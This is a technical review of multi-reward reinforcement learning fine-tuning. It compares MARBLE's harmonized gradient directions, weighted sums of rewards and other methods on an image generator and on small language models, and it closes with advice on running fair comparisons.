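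The stored weights were also fairly close to equal. The weight on object correctness often rose to about 0.3, while the weight on HPSv2 stayed below the equal share of 0.2 for most of training. The solver sets the weights using only the angles between the gradients, although Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weights partly reflect how hard each reward is to improve. For example, if the gradients of the three general scores have pairwise cosines of 0.5 and all other pairs of gradients are at right angles, the solver gives 0.29 to each of the two specialist rewards and 0.14 to each general score, whether or not the specialist rewards are harder to improve.

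### When the shortcut works for language models

The shortcut is exact for a plain policy gradient, because each rollout's contribution is proportional to its advantage. For the same reason, the weights don't need to sum to 1. But the program must normalize each reward before averaging. It must not normalize the result again within each group, because the second normalization would change the weights from prompt to prompt.

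Clipping breaks the equality. PPO and GRPO often make several updates with the same rollouts. For each token, they compute w, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. According to *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a token with a positive advantage contributes to the gradient only if w is below 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage only if w is above 1 − ε. Typically, ε is 0.2 (*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, 2026). The averaged advantage can have a different sign from the advantage for a single reward, which changes which tokens contribute to the gradient.

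Suppose two rewards with equal weights give a rollout advantages of +1 and −0.5, which average +0.25. The table shows the number that multiplies a token's ∇log π_θ in the update:

| w | Separate losses, then average | One loss on the averaged advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.3 | −0.325 | 0 |

At w = 1.3, separate losses make the token less likely, because clipping removes only the contribution of the positive advantage. The single loss does not change the token's probability.

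The two methods agree whenever w is within the limits or all the rewards give the rollout an advantage of the same sign. On the first update after sampling, w is 1 for every token, so the shortcut is exact if the developer makes only one update per batch. With more updates, it is a reasonable approximation as long as few tokens reach the limits. In a related result, Lu and Jiang prove that if an unclipped update would raise a reward by a clear margin, the clipped update won't lower that reward, provided that clipping removes a small enough part of the gradient.

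A developer who needs several updates per batch can instead use CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization). *ARLArena* (2026) explains that CISPO clips the importance weight w itself, treats the clipped weight as a constant and keeps the token's gradient. The gradient is then linear in the advantage, so the shortcut is exact for every value of w. *CorrGRPO* also relies on this linearity to rescale its updates.

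### Faults in multi-GPU training

Zhao and colleagues had not released their training code by May 2026, so anyone reproducing MARBLE then had to implement the multi-GPU procedure described earlier. The program has to keep the intermediate results of the shared forward pass until the last backward pass, then release them. After it averages each of the K gradients across the GPUs, every GPU solves the same small problem, gets the same weights and passes the same d to its optimizer.

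Zhao and colleagues warn against leaving the software's automatic averaging on, because it would average gradients across GPUs before the program extracts them and add K unnecessary rounds of communication. If the program clears the gradient after every pass, the main symptom should be slow training, since averaging a vector early doesn't change the result. Otherwise, the gradients accumulate. In the running example, the program would store g1, g1 + g2 and g1 + g2 + g3, or (4, 0), (4, 1) and (3.4, 1.8). Their pairwise cosines are all above 0.88, so the log would not show the conflict. Pairwise cosines that are all close to 1 are therefore a reason to check for this fault.

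Turning off the automatic averaging without averaging manually is worse, because each GPU computes different weights and a different update, and the copies of the model drift apart. Logging the weights from every GPU reveals this immediately, since they should be identical.

### When the optimizer turns the step away from d

Even when d is correct, the optimizer can turn it into a step that opposes a reward. Adam and AdamW keep a running average of past directions and rescale each parameter's share of the step, and either operation can cause this.

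By default, each update to Adam's running average gives 90% of the weight to the old average and 10% to the newest direction. Suppose the average is (0.4, 0.1), which opposes g3 in the running example, and every new direction is (0.2, 0.4). The average still opposes g3 for the next five steps and stops on the sixth. Rescaling can cause the same problem without any history. If the optimizer enlarges the first entry of (0.2, 0.4) more than 2.67 times as much as the second, the step opposes g3.

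Momentum also reduces the influence of MARBLE's full steps. A newly harmonized direction makes up only about a tenth of the running average, and most of the rest comes from steps with stored weights.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Update Mismatch*, measured how often this happens in physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation and its boundary conditions. They used ConFIG, a method whose direction opposed none of the losses, and then checked the optimizer's output. The ranges cover three equations, each with two and with three losses:

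| Optimizer | Steps that oppose at least one loss |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 51–86% |
| RMSProp (rescaling) | 0–25% |
| Adam (momentum and rescaling) | 13–65% |
| AdamW | 16–64% |

Their correction replaces the optimizer's step with the nearest one that opposes none of the current gradients. It reduced the average error in every setting, by 12% to 98%. In four of ten settings, ordinary Adam with this correction and no prior gradient adjustment beat all six gradient-combining methods without the correction. However, the correction needs all K gradients, so if MARBLE kept its shortcut, it could apply the correction only on full steps.

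*Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) proposes Cautious ConFIG, a correction that takes less computation. It sets to zero each entry in the optimizer's step whose sign differs from that of the same entry in d, then enlarges the remaining entries to compensate. The code takes three lines and needs only d besides the optimizer's step.

This mask never lowers the cosine between the step and d, but it doesn't guarantee a positive cosine with every gradient. In the running example, the step (3, 0.5) has the same signs as d = (0.2, 0.4), so the mask leaves the step unchanged even though it opposes g3. A mask that required agreement with every gradient would guarantee this, but Hattler and colleagues point out that it would keep only about one entry in 2^K if the signs were random, or 3% with five rewards.

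The reported results on three physics problems are 19% to 28% better than with ConFIG and Adam alone. The average errors over ten random seeds imply a larger improvement, of 30% to 35%.

Neither correction has comparable evidence from reinforcement learning, where the gradients are probably much noisier. Momentum averages out some of that noise, so the running average may be closer to the true gradient than the current mini-batch gradient. If so, forcing every step to agree with the current mini-batch could make training worse.

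### Measuring the actual parameter change

Because of these effects, a developer should measure how well each reward's gradient aligns with the actual parameter change, δ, as well as with d. On a full step, the K gradients are already available, so computing cos(δ, g_k) for every reward only requires saving a copy of the old parameters.

The table of inner products also shows how the direction that the stored weights would have produced on the same mini-batch aligns with each reward's gradient. If the stored weights' direction opposes a reward but the harmonized direction opposes none, the weights are out of date or the gradients' lengths are too unequal. If δ opposes a reward but the stored weights' direction opposes none, the cause is the optimizer or the KL penalty. Repeating the step once as a test, with the same optimizer state but no KL penalty, shows which of the two is responsible.

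Full steps use a different rule from the other nine, so the developer should also run the K backward passes on an occasional step that uses stored weights. A single negative alignment with δ may be noise, but a reward whose alignment with δ is negative on most of the measured steps needs attention, even if its alignment with d is always positive.

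## Comparing harmonized directions with weighted sums

MARBLE scores higher on all five training rewards than training on a weighted sum of those rewards. But much of its lead in image quality comes from normalizing each reward separately, which a weighted sum of advantages also does. On language models, harmonized directions have done better than weighted sums in some runs and much worse in others.

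### Results on an image generator

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with MARBLE and compared it with two other ways of training one model on several rewards. The first trains on the sum of the five rewards throughout. The second, staged training, follows a hand-built schedule from *DiffusionNFT* that trains on different rewards in turn, for 800, 300, 200 and 100 iterations.

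The table also gives the untrained model's scores with and without guidance, a sampling technique that makes an image match its prompt more closely. MARBLE's training did not use the last three scores.

| Score | Untrained, no guidance | Untrained, guidance | Weighted sum of rewards | Staged | MARBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object correctness | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Text legibility | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
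| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 | 21.53 | 23.80 | 22.83 |
| CLIPScore | 0.237 | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.293 | 0.286 |
| HPSv2 | 0.204 | 0.279 | 0.300 | 0.331 | 0.355 |
| Aesthetic | 5.13 | 5.36 | 6.15 | 6.01 | 6.59 |
| ImageReward | −0.58 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.53 |
| UniReward | 2.02 | 3.03 | 3.04 | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Zhao and colleagues write that training on a simple sum often makes the model worse. The model trained on the weighted sum has a lower PickScore and CLIPScore than the untrained model with guidance, but it beats the untrained model without guidance on every score in the table.

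MARBLE's lead over the weighted sum is large on some scores and very small on others. The results have no error bars, but a separate set of MARBLE scores from the ablations gives a rough idea of the variation. The two sets differ by 0.21 on PickScore and 0.01 on object correctness. MARBLE's PickScore lead of 1.30 is much larger than the difference between the sets, but its lead of 0.02 on object correctness could easily be chance.

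Staged training is the stronger competitor. It ties with MARBLE on object correctness and scores higher on PickScore and CLIPScore, while MARBLE scores higher on text legibility and HPSv2. The main argument for MARBLE here is convenience. Staged training requires someone to choose the order and length of the stages, and it often has to return to earlier rewards because their scores drop during later stages.

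Zhao and colleagues also average all eight scores, after standardizing each one across the models in their comparison. MARBLE gets 1.12 on this average and staged training gets 1.02. The ranking depends on the choice of scores. Six of the eight are learned scores of image quality or fit to the prompt, so object correctness and text legibility together make up only a quarter of the average. Zhao and colleagues also describe HPSv2 as one of four held-out measures, although it is a training reward.

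Twenty people unconnected with the project rated images from 1 to 5 to check the scores against human judgment. For each method, 30 images were drawn at random and shown with their prompts, but without revealing which method had produced them.

| Training | Fit to the prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | 3.60 | 2.79 |
| Staged | 4.26 | 3.58 |
| MARBLE | 4.63 | 4.41 |

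Zhao and colleagues do not claim that these results are statistically significant. Nearly everyone gives a bad image low ratings, so the 20 ratings of one image are not independent evidence about a method. If the images' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.21. MARBLE's lead over staged training would then be about four standard errors for image quality but less than two for fit to the prompt.

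They also correlated each automatic score with rated image quality and got 0.66 for HPSv2, 0.17 for PickScore and zero for CLIPScore. They conclude that staged training's lead on PickScore and CLIPScore doesn't mean that its images look better. But they pooled the images from all three methods. MARBLE has both the highest HPSv2 and the highest ratings, which raises the pooled correlation even if HPSv2 is unrelated to quality among MARBLE's own images. Correlations within each method would be a better test.

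### Where the gain comes from

Zhao and colleagues repeated the training, changing one part of MARBLE at a time. The weighted-sum column below repeats results from the main comparison, and the other columns come from these ablations.

| Score | Weighted sum of rewards | Equal weights on separate advantages | New weights on every step | MARBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object correctness | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
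| Text legibility | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| PickScore | 21.53 | 22.64 | 21.32 | 22.62 |
| CLIPScore | 0.267 | 0.272 | 0.267 | 0.283 |
| HPSv2 | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.301 | 0.355 |
| Aesthetic | 6.15 | 6.55 | 5.89 | 6.59 |
| ImageReward | 1.16 | 1.45 | 1.17 | 1.52 |
| UniReward | 3.04 | 3.42 | 3.04 | 3.45 |

The equal-weight variant normalizes each reward separately and takes a weighted sum of the advantages, with a fixed weight of 0.2 for each, so it doesn't need a solver. It still recovers all of MARBLE's lead on PickScore, 84% of its lead on HPSv2 and 81% to 93% of its lead on the three held-out scores. The exception among the learned scores is CLIPScore, where it recovers about 31%.

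The same variant does worse than the weighted sum of rewards on the two specialist rewards, object correctness and text legibility, probably because the rewards have different scales. The specialist rewards range from 0 to 1, while the average CLIPScores in the main comparison all lie between 0.23 and 0.30, so the specialist rewards probably dominated CLIPScore and HPSv2 in the raw sum. Normalizing each reward separately removes this advantage, so the general scores rise and the specialist ones fall.

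Adaptive weights then recover the loss, raising object correctness from 0.86 to 0.93 and text legibility from 0.89 to 0.96, and adding 0.011 to CLIPScore. The other scores barely change. In the learning curves, equal weights improve HPSv2 slightly faster at first but object correctness more slowly throughout.

A developer might get the same benefit from fixed weights that give object correctness more than an equal share and HPSv2 less. Training with the weights fixed at MARBLE's averages would show whether changing them during training matters, but Zhao and colleagues don't report such a run.

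Zhao and colleagues tried a raw sum with double weight on the two specialist rewards. Object correctness was 0.90 and text legibility 0.92, while PickScore fell to 21.06 and HPSv2 to 0.285. Doubling the weights on CLIPScore and HPSv2 would have been more informative, because the raw sum was already strong on the specialist rewards. They conclude that the main problem is adding the rewards at all, rather than a poor choice of weights, but two sets of weights are too few to establish this.

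The variant that computes new weights on every step is closest to the pure minimum-norm method, because every update is a fully harmonized direction. It did about as well as the weighted sum of rewards and worse than equal weights on all the learned scores. Using updates that oppose no reward on their own mini-batch is therefore not enough to explain MARBLE's results.

The variant runs the solver at a different frequency from MARBLE, and it also applies the weights to unit gradients on every step, while MARBLE applies them to raw gradients on nine steps out of ten. The results for different amounts of smoothing suggest that noisy weights are at least part of the problem. With a decay of 0.1, which leaves the weights almost unsmoothed, MARBLE did worse than fixed equal weights on four of the five training rewards and no better on the fifth.

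Training failed without gradient normalization before the solver, and Zhao and colleagues give no scores for that run. They report that differences in gradient length dominated the weights and often made them degenerate or unstable. This fits the fact that the minimum-norm solution tends to put most of the weight on the shortest gradients. The failed run shows that the solver needs normalized gradients, but not that a weighted sum does.

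The best final results came from training mostly with adaptive weights, then briefly with equal weights. Adaptive weights may therefore be most useful early in training, when the specialist rewards can still increase a lot.

### Nine algorithms on language models

Lu and Jiang compared nine existing algorithms on language models, along with their own method, COVER. Five of the nine combine rewards:

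- Linear uses a sum with equal weights.
- Dynamic adapts the weights during training.
- Lagrangian turns some objectives into constraints.
- Smooth Tchebycheff concentrates on the objective furthest from its target.
- PAMA solves a minimum-norm problem on the rewards instead of the gradients.

They class the other four (MGDA, Nash-MTL, GradNorm and FAMO) as gradient-level methods. GradNorm evens out the lengths of the gradients, and FAMO adjusts the weights according to how fast each objective improves.

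They say a run shows cross-objective interference if one objective falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range and by more than a noise threshold, while another objective improves after that peak. They chose 15% after seeing that accuracy-only training lost at most 11% of its range, while joint training lost 23% to 45%.

Of the 30 runs on MATH-500, 19 meet this definition, all but one of them on the two Qwen2.5 models:

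| Model | Runs with interference, out of 10 | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base | 8 | COVER and PAMA, which failed to learn |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT | 10 | none |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1 | only Linear interfered |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, MGDA lost the most accuracy, dropping 0.42 from its peak, while Linear lost 0.14. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Linear lost 0.20, while MGDA and Nash-MTL improved all three rewards. These are single runs, and the advantage over Linear may depend on the training algorithm. When Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO, Linear no longer showed interference on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but nearly every method still did on the two Qwen2.5 models.

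Each drop is also somewhat exaggerated, because the peak is the highest of up to 112 evaluations on about 100 test problems and so partly reflects luck. Training on accuracy alone has the same bias, but its drop was less than half as large as Linear's. Over steps 20 to 40, accuracy averaged 0.51 with training on accuracy alone and 0.47 with training on all three rewards, so most of the gap between the two final scores opened later.

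Larger models didn't solve the problem. Of the nine existing algorithms, Lu and Jiang tested only Linear and Dynamic at 7 to 8 billion parameters. With Dynamic, accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B-Base fell from 0.67 to 0.51. Accuracy also fell from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B and from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B-Base improved under both methods.

To explain this dependence on the model, they derive a constant μ. If μ is positive, a small gradient means the combined score is close to its maximum, so training can't stall far below it. They suggest that μ is small for models where the rewards interfere.

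But μ can't be positive under the theorem's own assumptions. Let p be the probability of the best answer, L its length in tokens, B the largest possible score and σ the largest singular value of the model's Jacobian. The sign of μ is that of

(p/(1 − p)) s*γ − 2Bσ

where s* is the best answer's score, at most B, and γ is at most about ε√L σ. The theorem assumes that no token has a probability above 1 − ε, which limits p/(1 − p) to 1/(Lε). The positive term is therefore at most about Bσ/√L, which is always smaller than 2Bσ. The theorem then holds trivially for every model, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

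The results on IFEval, the instruction-following dataset, are more reliable because they average three seeds.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Dynamic | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
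| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |
| Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |

Only Linear, Dynamic and COVER keep all three rewards above 0.69. This cutoff is just below Linear's lowest score, and lowering it to 0.67 would also include GradNorm. Nash-MTL's average doesn't show how much its runs differed: its helpfulness had a standard deviation of 0.31.

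MGDA's three scores also have a higher total than Linear's (2.50 compared with 2.31), even though Linear trains on that sum. MGDA raised helpfulness from its starting value of about 0.75, while Linear lowered it slightly. The totals are only roughly comparable, because each method's conciseness score depends on the average length of its own earlier answers.

On the dataset Lu and Jiang used, a developer could have matched or improved on MGDA's trade-off by choosing different fixed weights for the weighted sum. With 55% of the weight on helpfulness, the weighted sum's helpfulness and conciseness scores were within 0.01 of MGDA's, and the share of instructions followed was 0.07 higher, a difference of about four standard errors.

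### Why the two studies differ

The pure minimum-norm method did no better than a weighted sum of rewards in the image-generator study when it ran on every step, and it gave no consistent benefit in the language-model study. MARBLE's better results depend on changes to that method, mainly the separate normalization and the smoothed, reused weights.

The weighted-sum baselines also differ. Zhao and colleagues add rewards on very different scales, so normalization has a large imbalance to correct. Lu and Jiang scale every reward between 0 and 1, and all three MATH-500 rewards are 0 or 1. Their raw sum is probably better balanced, so normalization can help less.

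The image rewards are easier to satisfy together than accuracy and conciseness on MATH-500. Staged training produced one model that scored high on all five image rewards. On MATH-500, the conciseness reward keeps pushing against accuracy because answers have to be shorter than a running average to earn it. As the answers get shorter, that average falls, and the model has to shorten them again to keep earning the reward.

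A rule that protects every reward equally also protects this one. That could explain why MGDA lost so much accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, although Lu and Jiang don't test this. Gradient scaling could also matter, because with raw gradients MGDA would probably have given most of the weight to the nearly mastered clarity reward. Running MGDA on the same model with raw gradients, unit gradients and smoothed weights would separate these explanations.

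The studies also define success differently. Zhao and colleagues report only final scores for most methods, while Lu and Jiang look for declines from a peak. In Lu and Jiang's equal-weight run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy peaked early and then declined, but from start to finish it still rose from 0.02 to 0.36, and clarity rose from 0.03 to 0.99. A table of starting and final scores would not show the decline, so the run would look like a success.

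Finally, the image results come from a single generator. In the language-model experiments, switching from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 reversed the ranking of MGDA and the weighted sum, so MARBLE's lead may not carry over to other generators.

### The earlier dispute in multi-task learning

Researchers in supervised multi-task learning had a similar dispute in 2022. The usual approach is to train one network on several tasks by minimizing the sum of their losses. Many papers had reported that MGDA, PCGrad and related algorithms did better than minimizing this sum.

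Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared the plain sum with MGDA, PCGrad and three other algorithms. They gave every method standard regularization and used validation data to choose models, whereas several earlier papers had reported their results on validation data. No algorithm consistently beat the sum on three image datasets. Small differences are still possible, because the evidence is partly that confidence intervals overlap, and the intervals for CelebA, which has 40 tasks, come from only three runs.

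Kurin and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. Earlier work, including a study by Yu and colleagues, had found that PCGrad did clearly better there than the plain sum. When Kurin and colleagues normalized the rewards, enlarged the store of past experience and penalized large weights in the policy network, the plain sum did about as well as PCGrad on both 10 and 50 tasks. They suspect that the plain sum did poorly in earlier work because the rewards weren't normalized, and MARBLE's ablations suggest something similar. On 50 tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

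Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized algorithms work partly by limiting overfitting. MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, and on CelebA it ended with a higher training loss than the plain sum and began overfitting later than the plain sum did. Training with the plain sum and stopping early gave comparable results. This benefit may be smaller in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, where the model keeps producing new rollouts, unless the reward is faulty.

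Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, looked at the whole range of trade-offs. They trained translation models from English into two languages at once and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which is equivalent to changing the weights on the two losses. They then trained the same model with MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm and two other algorithms.

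For French with Chinese and French with German, every algorithm ended on the trade-off curve traced by the fixed weights. In most runs, the algorithms' weights barely changed during training, so the algorithms behaved much like fixed weighting. For French with Romanian, which had only about 610,000 training examples, fixed weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results for both languages. The specialized algorithms stayed near equal weights and did clearly worse.

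Computing separate gradients also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Xin and colleagues used the same computing time to train a network four times as deep on a fixed weighted sum. The deeper network improved the whole trade-off curve, which none of the specialized algorithms did.

These results are less decisive for problems with many rewards. Testing every combination of positive weights in steps of 0.1 takes nine runs with two rewards but 126 with five. An algorithm that reaches a good trade-off in one run would therefore be useful even if some fixed weights could match it. Xin and colleagues accept this as a fair goal, provided the algorithm works reliably when the developer's priorities change. Kurin and colleagues also acknowledge that the plain sum may do worse in settings they didn't test.

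The supervised results also don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where the rewards score the same rollouts and the model produces its own training data. Lu and Jiang give the closest retest for language models. Their IFEval results support the critics, because other fixed weights nearly matched or exceeded MGDA on every reward. Their runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base are evidence against the critics, because only the equal-weight sum showed interference.

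### How to run a fair comparison

A fair comparison should separate the effect of normalization from that of harmonization. The following runs do this by adding roughly one feature at a time:

| Run | What it adds to the run above |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of raw rewards | starting point |
| Equal-weight sum of normalized advantages | separate normalization |
| Fixed weights at the adaptive run's averages | a better balance between the rewards |
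| Smoothed adaptive weights | changes in the weights during training |
| Harmonized direction on every step | protection on each mini-batch |

If the third run does as well as the fourth, adaptation is useful only for finding the weights. Lu and Jiang included such a control for COVER. The comparison needs at least three rewards, because with fewer the solver makes no difference.

Every method should get the same tuning budget, measured in GPU hours. Zhao and colleagues report seven combinations of interval and decay for MARBLE but only two sets of weights for the weighted sum of rewards. Researchers should be able to use a fixed-weight baseline's share of the budget to try different weights. If the baseline trains faster, it should also get more steps or more rollouts per prompt.

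The learning rate needs particular care. Xin and colleagues simulated searches over three learning rates, each ten times the last, with different starting rates. The best result varied six to seven times as much between these searches as between random seeds, so rerunning the best setting with new seeds would miss most of this variation. A finer grid, with each rate about twice the last, reduces it.

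Several seeds are still necessary. In Lu and Jiang's equal-weight runs, final accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.03 to 0.05 between seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.04, a test at the usual 5% level needs about ten seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05. If ten are too many to run, the developer can still report the confidence interval, which will show that small differences remain uncertain.

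The results should include a curve for every reward, with its starting, peak and final values. The developer should decide in advance how to choose the checkpoint from validation data. If conciseness is one of the rewards, the curves should also show the length in tokens, because a conciseness score based on a moving average can't be compared between methods.

Which method scores higher on an average over rewards can also depend on the weights chosen. Xin and colleagues found that MGDA beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the evaluation score but lost to it when the two languages counted equally. Reporting results under several evaluation weights, or the full trade-off curve, makes such reversals visible.

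The test should include some measures that play no part in training or tuning. For images, these could be learned scores and blind human ratings, with every method generating images for the same prompts. For language models, people could compare different methods' answers to the same questions. The test should also cover at least two model families, since a result on Qwen2.5 alone would have given the wrong impression of Qwen3.
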